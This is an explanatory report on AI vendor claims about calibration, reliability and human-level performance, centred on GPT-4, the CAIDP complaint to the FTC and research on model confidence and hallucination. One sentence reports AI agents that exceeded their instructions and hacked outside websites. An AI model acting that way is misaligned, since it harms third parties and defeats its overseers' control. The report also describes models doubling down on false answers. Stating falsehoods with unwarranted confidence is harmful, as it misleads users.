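# Can AI language models be marketed as calibrated, reliable and human-level?

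## What did OpenAI claim about GPT-4, and why was it reported to the regulator?

AI language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text. The companies that develop or sell them, called vendors in this report, market them as assistants for research, writing, programming and advice, and claim that a model is accurate, that its confidence matches its knowledge, or that it performs as well as a person. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that ban against most sellers, including software companies. On March 14, 2023, the California company OpenAI released a language model named GPT-4. Sixteen days later, a nonprofit group complained to the FTC that the release was deceptive.

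### How a language model comes to answer questions

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that text included correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, strong and weak reasoning, and many ideologies. A model with only this training continues a document in whatever way is likely, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by listing more questions, as an exam paper would.

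The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge sample answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported that RLHF did not raise exam scores, and lowered them unless the company actively prevented it. Post-training steered how the model used abilities that came mostly from pre-training.

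A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, usually in the same fluent prose as a true one. OpenAI published an example of this kind of error. A test question asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley. The right answer was Perkins, since Elvis Presley's father was not an actor.

That question came from a benchmark called TruthfulQA. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. Another benchmark, MMLU, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI also gave GPT-4 exams written for people, and based its boldest claim on the results.

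### What OpenAI claimed and what it warned about

In both documents, OpenAI stated that GPT-4 "exhibits human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". This is a human-level claim, meaning a statement that a model matches or beats some group of people at some task. In the same sentence, OpenAI conceded that the model was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

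The evidence was a set of simulated exams, including the bar exam for US lawyers, on which OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers. Results on other tests varied widely. In its technical report, OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, and at about the 54th on the writing part. Its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the 5th percentile. It scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which US high school students take. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams, but some of the questions were in its training data, so the company also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower result.

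OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was more accurate than its earlier models but didn't promise a particular level of accuracy. The launch announcement reported that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests, while the technical report gave the gain as 19 percentage points. Both figures can be right, because the first is relative and the second is absolute. If they describe the same average, GPT-3.5 gave the ideal answer to about 47.5% of the questions (19 divided by 0.40) and GPT-4 to about 66.5%, so GPT-4 still fell short on roughly one question in three. OpenAI designed these tests to trip models up, so that figure doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. But a buyer couldn't tell from "40% higher" alone how much error remained.

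Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced GPT-4 on Twitter in a post that the blogger Christian reproduced. It was the shortest version of the message and had the fewest caveats. Murati repeated the human-level claim and called GPT-4 the company's "best-ever model on factuality, steerability, and safety". The post left out the concession about real-world scenarios but linked to OpenAI's page on the model.

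On the linked page, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable" because it hallucinated facts, made reasoning errors and sometimes accepted obviously false statements from users. The company urged great care in high-stakes settings, either by having humans review the output or by avoiding such uses altogether. It also said that the model could be "confidently wrong in its predictions", and that post-training had weakened the match between its confidence and its accuracy. In a launch-day news report, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, Guzman (2023) covered both the exam scores and the limitations that the model shared with its predecessors.

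### The complaint to the FTC

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research organization in Washington, filed its 46-page complaint on March 30, 2023. *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and argued that its commercial release violated Section 5. To show that the FTC had authority, CAIDP noted that OpenAI described its models as products and published prices for them. Deception was one of the complaint's eight headings, and the others included bias, children's safety, cybersecurity, privacy and OpenAI's secrecy about how it had built the model.

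CAIDP argued that, for the FTC's purposes, what people usually call hallucinations or fabrications "should best be understood as 'deception'". It cited a 2021 paper in which Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind suggested using the word for cases where a model's prediction causes a false belief in a user. That definition doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive.

CAIDP then cited the system card, a safety document OpenAI published with the model, to argue that progress could make the problem worse. OpenAI warned in it that hallucinations could "become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because people come to trust a model that is right about things they already know. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 tended to double down on incorrect information, often more convincingly than earlier models, because it used an authoritative tone or surrounded the error with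 accurate detail.

This is a persuasive account of how a person comes to believe a false answer, and it came from OpenAI. But the charge of deceptive marketing has a gap, because CAIDP did not explain how GPT-4's false answers amount to false statements by OpenAI about GPT-4. CAIDP also listed under the same heading the risk that GPT-4's users would produce propaganda or misleading advertisements, in which case the customer, rather than OpenAI, would be deceiving people. How far any of this meets the legal test of deception is a separate question.

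CAIDP came closer to OpenAI's actual claims in one paragraph of its complaint, where it challenged the exam results and the evidence behind them. It quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that OpenAI "may have violated the cardinal rule of machine learning" by testing the model on its training data. They considered the company's efforts to correct for this inadequate, and they objected more generally that such tests mislead when people use them to compare humans with bots.

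CAIDP's other main objection was that nobody independent had assessed GPT-4 before its release. It cited FTC guidance from 2021 that encouraged companies to commission independent audits and publish the results. OpenAI said it had engaged more than 50 outside experts to test the model adversarially, and in the technical report it said it was "committed to independent auditing". It attributed its decision to withhold the model's size, training data and training method to competition and safety. These points only partly answer the objection, because an independent evaluation is one that someone other than the vendor designs and runs. OpenAI had recruited the experts itself, from fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, mainly to look for dangerous behavior, and the factuality tests were its own.

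A larger difficulty for CAIDP was that much of its evidence came from OpenAI's own warnings. OpenAI had published GPT-4's faults alongside its scores, so it was hard to accuse the company of concealing them. CAIDP argued that the same passages showed OpenAI had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge of these risks". OpenAI's usage policy required businesses that offered its models to consumers in medicine, finance or law to disclose that they were using AI and that it had limitations. CAIDP called it unconscionable to sell a product with so many known risks and then disclaim responsibility. It also quoted FTC guidance, published ten days earlier, that merely warning customers about misuse is "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors". That guidance concerned people who use AI tools for fraud, so it gives less support to the idea that a warning is inadequate for an honest customer who reads it.

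CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate, to find that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, and to halt further commercial deployment of GPT models. Some AI researchers and executives had called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems only days before, and CAIDP cited their open letter in support. It also wanted:

- independent assessment before any future release and throughout a product's life
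- a public mechanism for reporting incidents that involve GPT-4
- a new FTC rule with baseline standards for generative AI, the class of software that produces text, images and similar content

These remedies mostly concern the product. Only the request that OpenAI comply with the FTC's AI guidance would have affected the company's marketing, because the FTC tells businesses there not to exaggerate what their algorithms can do.

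### What the FTC did

On May 18, 2023, Christabel Randolph of CAIDP told the FTC commissioners at an open meeting that the agency had not even acknowledged the group's complaint, according to the chronology in CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023). On July 10 the group filed a supplement describing investigations of OpenAI in other countries, including Italy, Canada, France and Japan.

Three days later, The Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents and answers similar to a subpoena. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the agency wanted to determine whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices, or in "deceptive practices relating to risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". A model can cause reputational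 harm by making up something damaging about a real person.

The demand also covered marketing. *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, an analysis by another law firm, FKKS, lists requests for all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities, accuracy or validity of OpenAI's products, all disclosures of their limitations, and any research into what consumers understood. The agency could use these documents to compare OpenAI's promises with its warnings and with what customers believed. That is a more direct way to investigate deceptive marketing than most of what CAIDP had proposed.

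CAIDP presented this as the investigation it had requested and wrote that the demand closely followed its complaint. The overlap in topics is weak evidence that the complaint prompted the investigation. In mid-November 2023, the group filed a 37-page second supplement urging the FTC to issue an order. CAIDP's chronology ends there, with the investigation open and no finding on whether OpenAI's claims about accuracy were deceptive.

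Later FTC inquiries involving OpenAI have had a different focus. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies to hand over data on how their chatbots interact with children and teenagers (Swift and Miller, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*, 2025). On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, amid disclosures that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The FTC had opened this investigation that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026), so it appears to be separate from the 2023 case.

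The FTC then sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, according to Curi's Axios report, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Curi's source said the FTC requested marketing materials and records of security incidents, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC is therefore again collecting what AI vendors tell their customers, though this time mainly because of safety.

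### Calibrated, reliable and human-level

The dispute over GPT-4 involved three claims that need different kinds of evidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 of them are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers, even though it is wrong 40 times. A model is reliable if its errors are consistently rare enough for the task. An error rate that is harmless in a pub quiz could be unacceptable in a pharmacy. A human-level claim compares a model with a particular group of people on a particular task, so it can be true even if the model fails at related tasks those people would find easy.

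GPT-4 showed that a model can have some of these properties without the others. OpenAI's technical report described the model as highly calibrated before post-training and less calibrated afterward, while its average score on multiple-choice exam questions stayed about the same. The version OpenAI sold outscored most human test takers on many exams, but OpenAI described it as not fully reliable.

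A GPT-4-class system, meaning a general-purpose language model at least about as capable as GPT-4 was at its release, was the state of the art in March 2023. Current models are far more capable, but their higher scores do not show whether a vendor can truthfully call them calibrated, reliable or human-level. The vendor needs separate evidence for each claim, from the model it is selling.

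## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated, and was GPT-4?

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right over many answers, so a single answer can't show whether it is calibrated. To test calibration, researchers collect a large set of answers with a confidence for each, mark every answer right or wrong, and compare the confidence with the share of answers that were right. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the calibration error was about ten times as large after post-training as before. What that result means depends on how OpenAI measured the error and how it obtained the confidence for each answer.

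### Two ways to measure it

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups from 0–10% to 90–100%. In each group they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign, and they give larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

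The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of answers, p is the confidence in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, and each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 25. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, which also totals 25. Dividing the combined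 50 by 200 answers gives a Brier score of 0.25, the same as for a model that assigned 50% confidence to every answer.

Now suppose the model gives the same 200 answers but attaches a confidence of 62.5% to each. Since 125 of the 200 are right, its calibration error on these questions is zero, even though 75 answers are wrong. Its Brier score also improves slightly, to 0.234. But the confidence scores no longer give users even a little help in deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers now have the same score.

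For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also reports how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example scores 0.58 with its original confidences and 0.5 once its confidence is 62.5% every time.

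Something similar happens in practice. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested how well the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini matched its accuracy when it labeled text. On a set of humorous headlines, the calibration error was 0.329. A statistical correction, fitted to examples with known answers, cut it to 0.031. The corrected confidence scores were about right on average but gave little indication of whether a particular label was correct, and their Brier score was still 0.235, almost the same as for the imaginary model that always gives 62.5% confidence.

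Unlike calibration error, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the expected score for a confidence p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.7. Any higher or lower confidence gives a worse expected score. Calibration error also depends on where researchers set the boundaries between confidence groups, so small differences between studies mean little.

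### Where the confidence comes from

Both formulas need a number for the model's confidence, and researchers have three common ways to get one. These methods produce different numbers for the same answer.

The oldest approach uses the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as its confidence in option B. Open questions are harder because the probability is split among many wordings of the same answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into another difficulty in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, with models that reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is very likely to come next, whether or not the reasoning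 was sound.

Researchers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This method, called stated confidence, works with any model that accepts text, and the model can respond in words or numbers. The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's stated confidence with how well its answer agreed with three further answers, using 99 trivia questions and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement scored only 0.765 and 0.790. Agreement did worse because the models often repeated their mistakes. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two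 of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers matched the wrong one. With so few errors the figures are rough, but they show that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

They also asked each model to judge its finished answer again, using differently worded prompts with the same meaning. A model's stated confidence depends partly on the wording of the prompt, which alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

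People who use a chatbot normally don't see its token probabilities, even when the vendor reports that these are extremely well calibrated. Developers can get them for some models, but Michael and colleagues could not get them for OpenAI's o3. Users could measure how often a model's answers agree by asking the same question repeatedly, but few have a reason to. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) describes the confidence a model states as the main way the average user learns how uncertain it is. Models usually state this confidence in words such as "probably" or "certainly" unless the user asks for a number.

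### GPT-4's calibration plot

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a plot of this kind for a subset of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A, B, C and D on every question, sorted these probabilities into groups, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. Before post-training, the calibration error was 0.007, so confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the error was 0.074.

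The gap of 7.4 points is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI's plot averages over all four answer letters, which keeps the number low. Suppose a model always puts 100% on one letter and gets 86% of the questions right, roughly GPT-4's score on the whole benchmark. Its chosen letters are right 86% of the time, a gap of 14 points. The three letters it gives 0% are each right nearly 5% of the time, a gap of about 5 points. Averaged over all four letters, its calibration error is only 7 points. A model that was always certain could therefore have scored about as well as the GPT-4 that OpenAI sold, though this doesn't mean that GPT-4 was always certain.

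OpenAI didn't use this plot to advertise GPT-4 as calibrated, and the plot couldn't have supported that claim. It covered only multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is always one of four options, and it measured token probabilities rather than anything in the text of GPT-4's replies to users.

Other tests from the period gave very different results for GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also used multiple-choice questions, taken from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. For its predecessor, GPT-3.5, answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time. This was a large improvement and a good result, but the researchers could run the test only on multiple-choice questions, and they described measuring calibration in longer answers as an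 open research area.

GPT-4 did much worse when it wrote freely. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), researchers had it write short biographies and checked the claims with an automated method. About 71.8% of the claims were accurate, and the calibration error was 0.282. That error equals the share of inaccurate claims, as it would if every claim counted as fully confident, because GPT-4's ordinary prose gave readers no usable sign of which claims to doubt.

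GPT-4 was also miscalibrated when predicting future events, giving probabilities that were too close to 0% or 100%. According to the blog post *Are language models good at making predictions*, events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time, and those it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated when asked were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a standard correction to both. So OpenAI's plot may have understated how well the product could report its own uncertainty. It is fair to say both that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training on one kind of multiple-choice question and that the product was overconfident on several other tasks.

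### What post-training changes

The damage to calibration that OpenAI reported plausibly comes from a change in the training objective. Pre-training scores a model's next-token predictions with a proper scoring rule, so accurate probabilities earn the best score on average. Post-training often optimizes something else, such as how much people like an answer, which doesn't require the probabilities to stay accurate.

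*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment on three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first had only pre-training. The second had also learned to imitate example answers, which, like pre-training, uses a proper scoring rule. The third had then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers by a method without such a rule. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The researchers grouped sampled answers by meaning, so their result extends beyond multiple-choice tests.

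The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in this format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The paper also blames poor calibration on neglect, because developers optimize what they measure, mostly accuracy, and common benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance.

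GPT-4's successors showed the same tendency. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave a token probability of exactly 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. After a correction fitted to each benchmark, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 0.048. A developer with enough labeled examples can thus correct much of the miscalibration for a known task, but someone who types an unexpected question into a chatbot gets no such correction.

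### Current models and stated confidence

The most direct recent comparison is ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, built to test stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
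- calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer
- recall of a specific word from a well-known book
- questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows selected results. The last column, calculated for this report as a comparison, gives the Brier score each would have received by stating its own overall accuracy as its probability on every question.

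| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
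| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models did well. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, used the whole confidence range and was mostly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, was far worse. Its confidence was nearly always close to 25% or above 80%, and had little relation to whether it was right. A buyer can't assume that a newer model, or another model from the same vendor, is equally well calibrated.

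ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models did worse than a random guesser who always says 25%, which would score 0.1875. That comparison is harsher than it seems. The guesser scores well because it is wrong three times out of four and its stated confidence reflects that, while a model that is right two-thirds of the time faces more uncertainty about each answer. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet it beat the constant-confidence score for its own accuracy, so its stated confidence did carry information. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed even this easier test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly equaled it.

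The volunteer had a lower calibration error than any model, but one person is too small a sample to show whether the models' calibration is human-level. Refusals also affect the scores, because the researchers replaced each one with a random answer at 25% confidence. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined many of the word-recall questions, mostly on copyright grounds. Vendors have since released stronger models than the ones tested.

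How well calibrated a model is depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. Michael and colleagues showed this in a preregistered study that tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test and when judging whether ready-made answers were hallucinations. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

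These question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval that changes the difficulty and little else. A model receives a person's sex and current age and estimates their age at death. It also gives the probability that its estimate will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US government life tables provide the real probability, so the researchers could compare the model's confidence with a known figure instead of marking each answer right or wrong. At a margin of one year, the models gave a probability of 34.2% on average when the real one was 9.6%, while at 20 years they gave 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

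Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The same model can therefore look overconfident, underconfident or about right on average, depending on the questions. A vendor could get a flattering figure for average overconfidence just by choosing the right mix of hard and easy questions.

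Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Five of them had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models, although the two groups made almost equally good estimates. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The chat models also gave 91.4% of their confidences as multiples of 5%, as people tend to do.

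Reasoning doesn't guarantee this result. Wang and colleagues studied three small open reasoning models on math problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses came with a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. They then trained one of the models with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but training had mostly moved its average confidence to a better level, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Between an easier and a harder math test, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

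### Accuracy information that models don't state

A model whose stated confidence is inaccurate may lack information about its own accuracy, or it may have that information and fail to express it. Miao and Ungar found evidence for the second explanation in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same questions 50 times and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to predict how often the model will get a question right.

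In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even when nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second probe could predict the model's stated confidence. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The model's stated confidence reflected little of the best available information about its accuracy.

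For each question, Miao and Ungar next adjusted the model's activations until its stated confidence matched the first probe's estimate. On a set of math problems, the calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are based on averages over 50 attempts, so they cannot be compared with results from ConfidenceBench, which scores single answers.

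The probe learned from thousands of marked attempts and may mainly detect which questions are hard, so the result is not enough to conclude that the models "know" when they are wrong. Detecting hard questions is still useful for calibration, since a model that lowered its confidence on them would avoid the main error in LifeEval. Miao and Ungar acknowledge that the largest commercial models may not work the same way, and customers have no access to activations in any case. But the result weakens one possible excuse for overconfidence, that a model cannot do better with the information it has.

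Miao and Ungar also found that asking for a confidence and a solution in one response made the mismatch worse. This seems to conflict with the good results of reasoning models on LifeEval. Part of the difference may be that Miao and Ungar's combined prompt required the model to state its confidence before it started solving the problem. They also tested much smaller models, which had not been trained specifically to reason.

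### What would make the claim testable

Vendors use the word "calibration" in several senses. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports an improvement in the "calibration of its engagement with potentially harmful requests", which concerns when the model raises objections. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic treats calibration there as part of honesty, meaning that the model expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. That is closer to the statistical meaning, but it can't be tested until someone defines how to measure "appropriate" uncertainty.

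For "our model is calibrated" to be a claim that a test could prove false, the vendor would have to specify at least:

- **The model and its settings.** GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench was 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting.
- **The source of the confidence.** If it is stated confidence, the exact prompt belongs in the claim, since rewording alone can move answers across a threshold.
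- **The questions.** Their subject, format and difficulty should match what customers ask. GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 0.329 on the humorous headlines and 0.624 when it rated a quality of emotion in text.
- **The marking.** Meyer and colleagues found that the answer key had marked four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong. A right answer with high confidence then looks exactly like overconfidence.
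- **The treatment of refusals and vague answers.** Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses such as "maybe", which were arguably honest expressions of doubt.
- **The measure and the pass mark.** A calibration error needs a companion such as AUROC, or the model that always says 62.5% would pass.

Sample size also matters. If a model is right on 90 of 100 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the test can't distinguish good calibration from moderate overconfidence. With 5,000 answers, the margin is less than one point.

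A claim that met these conditions might read: "When this version of the model answers our customers' tax questions with a stated confidence of 90% or more, it is right at least 90% of the time. It states that much confidence on at least half of the questions." An outside group could test this by drawing a few thousand real questions at random and marking the model's answers. If only 80% of the confident answers were right, the claim would be false.

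## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes confident falsehoods to two causes. Pre-training makes some false statements likely even if the training text contains no errors. Post-training could remove many of them, but developers compare models on tests that reward a guess over "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, so this is partly a vendor's account of faults in its own products.

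"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of its lead author's birthday. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's date of birth and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From recognizing true statements to writing them

The argument about pre-training compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. In a hypothetical test, half the statements come from error-free training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random, and each must be classified as valid or invalid.

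Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement it could write. Kalai and colleagues treat a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Two kinds of sorting mistake are possible, and both lead to false output:

- **A falsehood lands above the cutoff.** The model then writes it at least twice as often as it comes up in the test.
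- **A true statement lands below the cutoff.** A calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff the same total probability as they have in the training text. True statements are few and can take up only a little of it, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

Together these give a lower bound on the share of the model's output that is false:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ falsehoods) − δ

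The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after pre-training, because pre-training rewards accurate probabilities.

Birthdays show how the bound works. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it does no better than a coin toss on the sorting test. Doubling that 50% error rate gives 100%, so nearly every date it writes for such people should be wrong. This fits the odds of guessing, since a random date is right one time in 365. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, and current models rarely misspell words.

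### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing estimates how many facts are missing from a model's training text by counting those that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. By the same logic, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

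The formal result is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The bound holds with at least 99% probability under these assumptions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
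- There is only one way to write each answer.
- "I don't know" always counts as valid.
- The training examples contain no errors and cover the same mix of questions that users ask.

With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and s at 20%, the second and third terms subtract about two percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of the answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to this minimum.

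The result extends an earlier theorem that didn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that, with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

In this formula, n is the number of training documents. The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all the facts in the documents are true, and that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. It also assumes that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Real text is messier, but Kalai and Vempala chose these ideal conditions to show that errors arise even under them. One of their examples is posts that report who ate what, where and when. If half of such posts appear only once in the training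 text, a calibrated model would make up about half of the posts of this kind that it writes.

The formula can't predict a particular product's error rate. Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that the strength of the relationship between one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination varied considerably with the model and the data. They drew only qualitative conclusions from it.

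The floor also doesn't cover every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in references to books and articles, which usually appear in many places. Models are nonetheless notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A vendor therefore can't excuse an invented citation by pointing to the theorem.

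### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about one-off facts. Whether that improves its test scores depends on how the test treats wrong answers.

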